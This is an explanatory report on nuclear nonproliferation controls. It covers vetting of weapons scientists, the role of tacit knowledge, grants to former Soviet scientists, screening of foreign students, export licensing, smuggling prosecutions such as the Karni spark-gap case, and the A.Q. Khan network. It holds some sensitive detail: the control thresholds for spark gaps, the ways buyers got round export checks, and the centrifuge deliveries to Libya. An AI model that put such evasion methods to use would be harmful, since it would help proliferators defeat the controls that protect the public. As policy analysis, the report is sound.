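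The rules on Restricted Data also apply to people who have never asked for a security clearance. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a radical American magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had assembled the article from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication.

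The lawsuit drew attention to the secret. Other people began collecting information on hydrogen bombs as a matter of free speech. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a revealing report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

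The government won the only ruling on whether to block the article, but the secret became public anyway. No higher court decided whether the government may silence a private citizen in this way, and *Restricted Data* describes the outcome as inconclusive. The law works better on employees, who have agreed to keep secrets and can lose their clearances and jobs if they talk, and in practice it depends heavily on vetting.

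### Skills that documents do not contain

Tacit knowledge is the best reason to worry about where weapons scientists go, even if a determined reader can work out the basic design. People acquire this knowledge through practice and can't fully write it down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from written instructions.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that building a bomb depends on tacit skills. They had interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. In their view, if everyone stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent have been "uninvented". The documents would survive, but anyone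 who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original work. They suggested that this might take two generations.

The first bomb-makers badly underestimated the job. In May 1942, Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for Los Alamos provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Within three years, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

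*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, notes that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build theirs, even though it had Fuchs's description. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, so it is hard to tell from this comparison how much of the four years went on learning skills and how much on waiting for plutonium.

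Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of Livermore, which the United States opened in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. It had full access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos and no shortage of material, but its first two test bombs failed, and one did not knock down the tower it stood on. Livermore's designers were trying something new, which must explain part of the failure, but they also had no experience of building a bomb. Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about fifty such people even at the height of the Cold War.

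In a smaller example from Iran, centrifuges kept breaking for no obvious reason. The engineers discovered that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the spinning parts. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) uses this to show how much a program can suffer from lacking simple workshop experience. Anyone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have told them to wear gloves. But the engineers found the answer themselves, probably in weeks, so they lost some machines and a little time.

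### How much difference tacit knowledge makes

MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded three points against their argument. People trying to build a bomb now know that it is possible, which the scientists of 1942 did not, and this encourages them to keep trying. They can learn many of the skills through work on civilian reactors or conventional weapons. And nobody can rule out that a group with stolen fissile material might build a crude bomb without most of the skills that governments have wanted for their arsenals.

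Others object to the idea of uninvention itself. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that people can rebuild from scratch anything they once built from scratch. That is surely true, but MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that rebuilding would be slow. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction and thought the delay might give inspectors and intelligence agencies time to notice. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes a middle position by treating the loss of skills as one part of dismantling a weapons program, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

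A more serious objection is that the delay may be getting shorter. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that better manufacturing tools and easier access to information should eventually enable even developing countries to make weapons, and that this may already have happened with the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two years on average, while Pakistan took six with a more complicated stolen design. If so, a country could do without foreign experts, and stolen plans without the designers' experience might even slow it down.

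Dennis seems roughly right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but rarely stops it for good. A foreign expert is therefore useful to a government that wants a bomb, though less useful than the fissile material.

### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

Controlling nuclear knowledge mattered a great deal in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. Between 1991 and 1994, state funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent. At Snezhinsk, one of Russia's two main weapons design laboratories, staff had gone unpaid for more than five months when the director killed himself in 1996.

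Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire former Soviet weapons scientists. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A sister body in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, soon followed. The scientists proposed civilian research, such as work on reactor safety or vaccines, and the centres paid those whose projects they approved, usually directly. The Moscow centre also tried to find Western partners and commercial uses for Russian discoveries, according to Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs*.

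The grants were voluntary, and most of the scientists were glad to have them. They were also a mild way for Western governments to watch the scientists, because anyone who wanted the money had to say what he was working on and accept audits.

By its own count, the Moscow centre eventually supported more than 70,000 scientists and technicians. Many of them worked on the projects only part-time and kept their old jobs. Permanent new work was much harder to provide. In a separate program, the US Department of Energy aimed to create 11,000 long-term private jobs for displaced weapons scientists by 2019. Lee reports that it had created about 4,000, or 37 percent of the target, by late 2005.

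The mass departure of weapons scientists to hostile states never happened. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most of those who emigrated went to the West. There were worrying exceptions. Dennis cites evidence that Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, taught Iranians to make fast-acting detonators. Danilenko denied having been a nuclear weapons scientist.

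It is hard to know how much credit the grants deserve. Lee offers two other explanations for improved security at Russian nuclear sites that could also apply to the scientists. The economy recovered, and by 2002 the average monthly salary at nuclear research sites was $209, compared with $146 for Russians in general. The Federal Security Service, the main successor to the KGB inside Russia, also tightened its control over the closed nuclear cities and often placed its own officers in senior security posts. If this control kept scientists at home, then watching people did work, though by much less friendly means than the grants.

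Western grants could not stop cooperation that the Russian government wanted. Lee notes that Russia sent thousands of specialists to Iran to work on the Bushehr power station, and he calls this a brain drain of sorts. A scientist could also stay at home, accept a grant and send designs abroad by email.

Russia later lost interest in the Moscow centre and withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* linked the decision to withdraw to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. The Kyiv centre stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and helped Ukrainian scientists whose work the war had disrupted. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Kyiv centre, along with dozens of other international bodies.

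### Asking the scientists

The best evidence on whether the grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth of them said they would consider working in a "rogue" state.

The summary of Ball's December 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, describes a survey of scientists at twenty institutes across Russia. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Overall, 21 percent were willing to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The figure was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest.

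These figures are slightly inconsistent. If half the sample had grants, the overall figure should be 18.5 percent, the average of 12 and 25 percent. Weighting or missing answers might explain the gap, which makes little difference to the main result.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the grants caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, about one grant in eight changed a scientist's mind. But the centres did not award grants at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better English, more Western friends or stronger careers, all of which would make North Korea less attractive. Comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants would partly deal with this, but the 25 percent figure combines unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied. The State Department's science centre program also funded the survey, which was meant to measure that program's effects.

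The survey's larger gap was that Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, which employed the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Ball and Gerber instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Those who had done weapons work were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, which is a little reassuring. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing.

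Considering a job abroad is much easier than taking one, and the survey question covered peaceful research too, so the answers are better evidence of temptation than of what people would have done. The share of Russian scientists who moved to these four countries was clearly below a fifth. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad, so many of them evidently thought some monitoring of their own profession was reasonable.

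### Students and visitors

Carrigan found that countries that succeeded in building a bomb almost never hired foreigners for important work. They sent their own people abroad to learn and then brought them home. She thought governments were worrying about foreign experts moving to these countries when they should have worried about this training. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one of them later led South Africa's atomic energy board. While the West was paying Russian scientists to stay in Russia, Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites, and other governments took little notice.

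Her evidence supports checks on students and visiting researchers, but it also shows how hard such checks are to design. South Africa's trainees mostly studied peaceful technology, often under an American program meant to spread it. A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, had studied metallurgy at European universities, and his degree would probably have looked harmless.

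In December 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 called on all states to be vigilant and prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its development of missiles for nuclear weapons. It left each government to decide which subjects these were and how to check.

Britain introduced its Academic Technology Approval Scheme in 2007, replacing a voluntary arrangement under which universities could ask the government about an applicant. A foreign student who wants to do postgraduate work in certain science or engineering subjects must now get a certificate from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa. The application covers the student's proposed research, earlier studies, funding and referees. Britain extended the scheme to visiting researchers in 2021, having already widened its purpose to include advanced conventional weapons.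 Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt.

*The Guardian* reported in 2023 that refusals had risen from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022. Much of the increase probably reflects concern about China's armed forces rather than nuclear proliferation.

American consular officials send visa applications in sensitive fields to other agencies for review. A 2012 law also requires them to deny visas to Iranians who want to study for a career in Iran's energy industry or nuclear program.

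Critics complain that these rules judge people by their nationality. An Iranian student may have left because she opposes the government, and long checks can make her lose a university place even if she eventually passes. The Netherlands went further than most countries by barring Iranians, including those who were also Dutch citizens, from certain nuclear sites and degree courses. Some of them sued, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the ban was unlawful discrimination. The government had said it was carrying out Resolution 1737, but the courts held that the resolution did not require a blanket ban.

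Supporters reply that nationality is relevant when the danger comes from a government. Iran can pay for its citizens' studies, offer them jobs and put pressure on their families at home, which it cannot easily do with a Canadian. Carrigan's history partly supports this. But nationality is a poor guide to individuals. Fuchs was a British subject by the time he reached Los Alamos. Britain's scheme is easier to defend than the Dutch ban because British officials consider each person's research and background, though only for some nationalities.

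The rules on Iranians have recently become stricter, at least on paper. The Security Council's call lapsed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, along with the other UN sanctions, but Iran, Russia and China say the restoration is invalid. In June 2025, the United States suspended entry for most Iranians, including students, mainly citing terrorism and Iran's failure to cooperate on security checks. As a nuclear control, the suspension is very broad because it applies to students in every subject.

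These students may be able to learn the same physics in Iran, Russia or China, but they would miss practice in a good laboratory, which is harder to replace. Britain does not publish its reasons for individual refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people it turned away would have taken such skills to a weapons program.

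## Export controls and the investigation of buyers

A weapons programme needs equipment as well as people and fissile material. An enrichment plant requires pumps, special steels and precise machine tools, and a bomb requires very fast electrical switches. Private companies make most of these things and sell nearly all of them to honest customers, so a government that wants to keep them out of a weapons programme has to find out who is buying them.

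### From an order to a licence

Under the NPT, members may supply states without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make fissile material only if the material is under safeguards. The treaty does not list the equipment, so the main exporters formed the Zangger Committee in 1971 to agree on what the words covered, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Their list is called the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

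In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporting governments began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. According to the group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its guidelines are not legally binding and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Governments write the guidelines into their own laws.

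Suppose a medical supplier in Pakistan asks an American manufacturer for six triggered spark gaps, which are high-speed switches that fit in a coat pocket. Hospitals use them in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also set off a nuclear weapon. The manufacturer checks the Commerce Department's control list, which follows the suppliers' list and covers spark gaps that fire within 15 microseconds and can carry a peak current of at least 500 amperes. These switches meet both criteria, so the manufacturer needs a licence to export them to Pakistan.

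The manufacturer then asks for an end-user statement, in which the customer names the hospital, describes the use and promises not to pass the goods on. It also checks the customer, the hospital and the shipping agent against government lists of people and firms. If none is listed, it sends the application to the Commerce Department, which can consult the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which normally have 30 days to respond.

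Officials try to establish whether the hospital exists, whether it has a lithotripter and whether six is a sensible number. They can search intelligence files for the buyer and check for earlier refusals. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another when they refuse to license a dual-use item (one with both nuclear and ordinary uses), and they have agreed not to approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. The department may then approve the export, with or without conditions, or refuse it, and it can send someone to the hospital before or after delivery.

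Checks after delivery can work very well. In the 1990s, Iraqi hospitals asked for small numbers of switches called spark gaps. The IAEA confirmed that every one was used properly, according to an agency spokesman cited in Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005). The Iraqis had to return each old spark gap to get a new one. But Iraq was under UN sanctions, and few other countries would accept such terms.

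### Why lists of goods were not enough

Export control lists set technical thresholds, and a buyer can order goods that fall just outside them. A spark gap that fires in 16 microseconds is not on the list, though it may be good enough for a patient engineer. Governments could tighten the thresholds, but each change would require licences for more ordinary goods.

Buyers can also get around export controls by buying unlisted machines and parts and using them to build equipment that is on the trigger list. Iraq did this in the 1980s for its secret programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* gives this as a reason for the second list, which covers dual-use goods. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Britain had known as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but without regular meetings it took several years to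 arrange even piecemeal controls with other suppliers.

Twenty-seven countries agreed on the new list in 1992, the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The list had some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, and took effect in January 1993.

Even a good list would not have fully solved the problem with Iraq, because some governments knew about its purchases and allowed them. Iraqi interests bought Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, in 1987, and the British government licensed its exports to Iraq. The managing director, Paul Henderson, was meanwhile telling British intelligence about his Iraqi customers, but other policies mattered more to the authorities. Customs later prosecuted him and two colleagues for misleading the licensing officials, and the trial collapsed in November 1992 when a former minister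 admitted that the government had known the tools could have military uses.

After Iraq, governments turned increasingly to "catch-all" rules, which can apply to goods that are not on any control list. Germany, whose companies had supplied a good deal of Iraq's equipment, adopted one in the early 1990s, the European Union agreed on one in 1994, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004. Under the American version, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item if he knows it will be used in nuclear explosive work. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if he deliberately avoided finding out. The government can also tell him that a particular sale needs a licence.

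Export controls can depend on the buyer as well as the goods. A pump may need no licence if a dairy is buying it but need one if a weapons laboratory is, so the exporter has to assess the customer. To help, the Commerce Department publishes "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, an offer of cash for an expensive item that most firms would finance, or a buyer with little business history. In effect, the government asks sales staff to watch their customers and report suspicions.

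### Lists of people and the resolution of 2004

An exporter can recognise a dangerous buyer more easily if the government has named him. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which began in 1997, names organisations that exporters may need a licence to supply, even with everyday goods. The department's Denied Persons List names people and firms that have lost the right to take part in American exports, often after a conviction. The Treasury keeps a list of people whose assets American banks must freeze.

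The case of Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani living in Maryland, shows that restrictions on buyers extend to goods, such as scissor lifts, that would not appear on a list of nuclear equipment. He bought or tried to buy valves, cranes, scissor lifts and other goods for restricted organisations in Pakistan, including its atomic energy commission, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2011). The Washington Times (2012) reported that he received three years in prison.

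The UN Security Council has also sanctioned individuals. Resolution 1737 of 2006, which also restricted the teaching of Iranians, required states to freeze the assets of listed people and organisations in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. In March 2007, the council added Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom inspectors never interviewed, to the list. Governments can put someone on such a list without a trial, sometimes on evidence he can't see, which makes the lists quick to use and hard to challenge.

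Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, does not list individual people but applies to every country, including those that never joined the NPT or the suppliers' clubs. The NPT binds states, and until 2004 many of them had no law against private citizens trading in bomb parts. The resolution requires every state to prohibit "non-state actors", meaning people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority, from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. States must also guard and account for sensitive material, control exports and end users, and punish people who break the export rules.

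UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control exports but leaves the details to them. A committee collects reports on what each state has done, but it has no inspectors and no power to penalise a state that passes a law and doesn't enforce it. A legal ban also does little unless somebody investigates the traders.

### Asher Karni's spark gaps

Asher Karni, an Israeli businessman in Cape Town, dealt in advanced electronics. In June 2003, Humayun Khan, whose company in Islamabad supplied the Pakistani military, emailed him to ask for triggered spark gaps. (Khan was not related to A.Q. Khan and worked separately from him.) Karni asked the manufacturer's French sales representative for a price. The representative told him he would need an American export licence and would have to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use.

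The control worked at first, and Karni told Khan on 12 June that he would not pursue the deal. Five days later, Khan replied, "I know it is difficult but that's why we came to know each other", and offered end-user information for a "genuinely medical requirement". Karni answered "WILL DO" nine hours later, according to Mother Jones.

Karni used a broker in New Jersey, who ordered 200 spark gaps inside the United States for shipment to Cape Town in three batches. American rules allowed exports to South Africa for medical use without a licence. Karni's office named Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto as the end user, but the hospital knew nothing about the order and did not acquire its first lithotripter until November 2004. A spokesman for the manufacturer, PerkinElmer, told Mother Jones that customers usually ordered five or six spark gaps.

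The authorities learned of the plan from an anonymous informant, although an order for 200 should have been suspicious in itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), the informant contacted American agents in July 2003 and named the goods, the broker and the route. The informant had evidently seen Karni's emails. Suspicion fell on people at Karni's former employer, which had dismissed him the year before for competing with it, but Mother Jones could not identify the informant.

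The agents asked PerkinElmer to disable the spark gaps and go ahead with the sale so that they could see where the goods went. The first 66 reached Cape Town on 6 October and Islamabad on 21 October, by way of Dubai. On 11 December, American agents searched the broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's. Three weeks later, Karni flew to Denver with his wife and daughter for a skiing holiday, and agents arrested him at the airport.

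Karni pleaded guilty in September 2004. The sentencing guideline range was 87 to 108 months, but the judge gave him 36 because he had helped the investigators. A grand jury indicted Khan in April 2005. Khan, who was in Pakistan, said somebody else had ordered the goods in his name. American law enforcement officials had complained that the State Department, anxious not to offend an ally, would not let agents go to Pakistan to question him.

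Seema Gahlaut, a researcher on export controls at the University of Georgia, estimated a fifty-fifty chance that nobody would have discovered Karni's deals without the informant's tip. His oscilloscope shipments suggest that the chance may have been higher. Oscilloscopes display fast electrical signals, and the best of them are useful in testing nuclear weapons. In March 2003, before the tip, Karni sent a controlled model to Pakistan through Cape Town without a licence, and nobody stopped it. He sent two more in August, after the tip.

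Mother Jones reported that South African law did not forbid the re-export of spark gaps. This is doubtful, because the South African Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002) had already placed controls on everything on the suppliers' dual-use list. If the report was wrong, South Africa had the rule but did not notice the shipments by itself. The stakes were also lower than the term "nuclear trigger" suggests. Pakistan had tested bombs in 1998, so the spark gaps could at most have helped it enlarge the arsenal it already had.

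### A case from 2026

On 3 June 2026, agents in California arrested Jamshid Ghomi, a dual citizen of Iran and the United States who ran a computer networking company in Tehran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* alleges that from 2017 to 2023 his company supplied American network equipment to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's enrichment programme. He allegedly made hundreds of purchases through his own eBay and PayPal accounts and sent the goods to intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. He is also accused of arranging the smuggling of more than 250 tonnes of equipment to Iran between 2014 and 2018, most of it for other customers.

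These are allegations, and the law presumes Ghomi innocent. A judge denied him bail the day after his arrest, according to *Businessman Denied Bail in Iran Sanctions Violations Case* (2026).

Enriching uranium does not require network switches, and it would be hard to argue that Iran's programme depended on this supplier. The case is more useful as an example of investigative method. American sanctions forbid almost all unlicensed exports to Iran, so the investigators did not have to prove that the equipment was special. They had to connect Ghomi with his purchases, front companies and money, and much of the evidence they describe is financial. Tax investigators worked alongside the Commerce Department. The investigators say Ghomi brought more than $15 million from Iran into the United States, described it as an inheritance, and never reported an annual income above $20,684, yet claimed over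 $1.7 million in mortgage interest. His finances might have drawn a tax inspector's attention even without any suspicion of a link to Iran's nuclear programme.

The buyer was checking people too. According to the affidavit, the Iranian atomic energy organisation made Ghomi's company register as an approved vendor.

### How well the controls work

In 2008 and 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, tried to get round the controls. Kutz (2009) described the operation to a congressional committee in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*. The investigators set up a bogus company with a website and a rented mailbox, invented customers, and obtained eleven kinds of sensitive military and dual-use items, one of them on loan, from American sellers. In January 2009, they bought a triggered spark gap by email for $735. The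 manufacturer had them fill in a form about the device's use, accepted a fictitious name with a valid credit card, and quoted a price for up to 100 more.

The manufacturer had broken no law. A company may sell such things inside the United States without checking the buyer, unless it knows or has reason to know that the buyer intends to export them. Some sellers did more than the law required, but with little success, including one that ran a public-records check on a fictitious person and found nothing suspicious.

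The investigators then posted dummy versions of some items, in plain boxes with false paperwork, to a country that smugglers were known to use as a stopover. Foreign police who knew about the test received the boxes unopened. American officials were not surprised, and told Kutz that nobody could search every parcel and traveller leaving the United States.

Real buyers have used the same gap. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Two Plead Guilty in Pakistan Illicit Procurement Case* describes three men who bought goods for Pakistani state bodies, including the atomic energy commission. They told every American seller that the goods would stay in the United States, and so avoided both the export licence requirement and questions about the end user.

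The GAO test measured the weakest part of the system. The investigators never applied for a licence, so the results do not show how well officials judge an application. They also bought small quantities, whereas a weapons programme may have to order many times, giving people more chances to notice. Still, the test suggests that paperwork alone would probably not stop a competent buyer.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of success because nobody knows how many smugglers remain free. The Justice Department reported charges against more than 145 people for export offences in the year to September 2008, about 43 percent of them in cases involving Iran or China, but the total included cases over arms and other goods with no nuclear use. Many recent cases also involve goods with no nuclear use, such as the electronic components in the conviction reported in the Associated Press' *US citizen is found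 guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026).

Some buying networks allegedly operate for more than a decade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Pakistani-Canadian National Arrested for Years-Long Scheme to Circumvent U.S. Export Control* describes the 2025 arrest of Mohammad Jawaid Aziz. Prosecutors accuse him of buying for Pakistan's nuclear, missile and drone programmes from 2003, the year of the Karni investigation, to 2019.

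Investigations also take a lot of staff. The Justice Department thanked six federal agents and four South African officials by name for their work on the case against Karni, who stood to make about $80,000 from the spark gaps. In recent years the Commerce Department has had only roughly one or two hundred criminal investigators to cover all kinds of exports. It can't put many of them on one middleman, so it depends on informants and companies to tell it where to look.

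Mother Jones, citing an earlier GAO report, says that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not tell one another about 45 to 65 percent of their export refusals. A buyer turned down by one country can then try another that does not know about the refusal.

### The burden on honest traders

Most of the people who go through these checks have done nothing wrong. According to Mother Jones, the Commerce Department's control list covered about 3 percent of the goods the United States exported in 2005. Exporters have to classify their products, screen their customers, wait for licences and keep the records for five years. A large company can employ specialists for this, but a small one may find it simpler to refuse every order from Pakistan. A hospital there with a real need for spark gaps then has to find another supplier or do without. A customer who shares a name with someone on a sanctions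 list may face long delays before he can prove he is a different person.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2007) observed that it had become harder to stop dangerous sales while letting legitimate trade through. Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have complained that the group, in which they had no say, deprives them of technology. The group replies that its members have refused listed items to few NPT states, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear work outside safeguards. This is a fair answer about refusals, but it leaves out the orders that cautious companies never accepted.

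There is a good case that export licensing is commercial record-keeping and not surveillance. A licence application lists the goods, quantity, buyer and intended use, which most businesses record anyway. The exporter submits this information to the government, much as it submits a tax return. No official has to follow anyone, and people who never buy controlled goods will hardly notice the system. Even checking for false names is closer to a bank's identity check on a new customer than to watching people with a street camera.

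The argument is strongest for ordinary licences and weaker when the papers are false. Karni's papers named a real hospital and a plausible medical use. Agents exposed him by using an informant who had seen his private correspondence, secretly doctoring a shipment and carrying out searches on two continents. This was a targeted investigation of one man, based on a specific tip, and it did not require agents to read the mail of every electronics dealer in Cape Town.

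The rule on "deemed exports" is harder to classify. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to her home country, which may require a licence. An engineering company therefore has to ask about its employees' nationality before showing them certain drawings. An Iranian engineer in Ohio may have to wait for a licence to read a colleague's document, even though she has bought nothing and nobody suspects her of anything.

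## How the A.Q. Khan network was found and broken up

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the largest known nuclear smuggling network. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, bought parts abroad for Pakistan's bomb programme, and later sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Security services knew about him almost from the start and let him go on trading for years while they watched, but they eventually broke up his network by following people.

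### Khan in the Netherlands

In 1972, Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did centrifuge work for Urenco, a uranium enrichment company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Late that year, he spent time at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating German reports on an advanced centrifuge, although his clearance covered only restricted work.

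Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan, told the Dutch security service that Khan was spying for Pakistan. According to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), the service already knew. In October 1975, Khan's employer, FDO, moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan in December and did not return to his job.

Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio in August 2005 that Khan had not been arrested because the CIA wanted the Dutch to share what they knew but leave him free so that it could follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). Rediff (2005) reports that Lubbers also said the Dutch intelligence service had asked his ministry not to act, and that the Netherlands held back again in 1986 at the CIA's request. In a separate report, Rediff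 said the US State Department had declined to comment on events so long past. Lubbers was in a position to know, but his account is one politician's recollection after thirty years.

The Dutch government held an inquiry in 1979. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel has published papers from it, including FDO's letter recommending Khan and letters he sent from Pakistan to former colleagues. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a summary of a radio investigation, reports that he took more advanced technology than ministers had admitted, and that they had kept this from parliament since 1979.

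In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors, and the government dropped the matter, according to Dawn. Anita Leeser, the judge who had convicted him, said in 2005 that his court files had disappeared and that she suspected a political motive.

### From buyer to seller

Khan took charge of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. He could not buy complete centrifuges, so he ordered parts and machine tools from foreign firms and middlemen, some of whom he had known in the Netherlands. Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* follows one of them, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum valves, also began working with Khan in the 1970s. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory and later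 became his chief organiser.

By the mid-1980s, Khan had two proven centrifuge designs and a list of people who could supply the parts. The P-1 followed a Dutch design, and the faster P-2 followed a German one. He could now offer other governments the designs and suppliers he had assembled for Pakistan.

Iran, the first buyer, received P-1 drawings and some parts in about 1987, and more parts and P-2 drawings in the mid-1990s. Tahir told investigators that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran in 1994 or 1995. According to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and was taken to the flat where Khan stayed in Dubai. Arab News reported that Iran has acknowledged buying from the network but says its programme is peaceful.

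Much less is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in 2006 that Khan had sent it nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. Most accounts date the deliveries to the late 1990s and the years just after.

Libya later opened its programme to inspectors, so its purchases are the best documented. Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official decided that the country lacked the skilled people. A deal in 1991 produced little, partly because the UN imposed an embargo on Libya the next year, and much of the equipment stayed in a store in Dubai. Some of it went to Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives these deliveries to Libya:

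| Date | What Libya received |
|---|---|
| January 1991 | Drawings and some parts for P-1 centrifuges |
| 1997 | 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more |
| September 2000 | Two P-2 centrifuges; two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride |
| February 2001 | One large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride |
| Late 2001 | A workshop for making precision parts |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon |
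| From December 2002 | Large quantities of P-2 parts, without the rotors |

Libya had ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, which could have enriched enough uranium for several bombs a year if they had all worked. It never had a working P-2 plant because the rotors, the spinning tubes that do the enriching, did not arrive. Libya tested its first P-1 successfully in October 2000 and started to build three small groups of them, but finished none. By the usual estimates of their output, all 220 of its P-1s together would have needed about ten years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

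### How the agencies got inside

Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that by early 2000 intelligence had shown that Khan was discussing the sale of nuclear technology and had placed him at the centre of an international network. An American presidential commission on intelligence, which reported in 2005, wrote in *Case Study* that American intelligence knew by 2000 that the network was shipping centrifuges to Libya, and later learned that Khan had also supplied a weapon design. The commission credited the "penetration" of the network for this knowledge and judged that technical intelligence, such as satellite images, had contributed little to assessments of Libya's nuclear programme.

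The commission kept the methods secret, so the public record does not show who informed on Khan or whose telephones the agencies tapped. The best-known recruits are Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco. Friedrich supplied valves and expertise, and Marco handled the family's business with Tahir. Urs trained technicians in Dubai and then helped run a factory in Malaysia.

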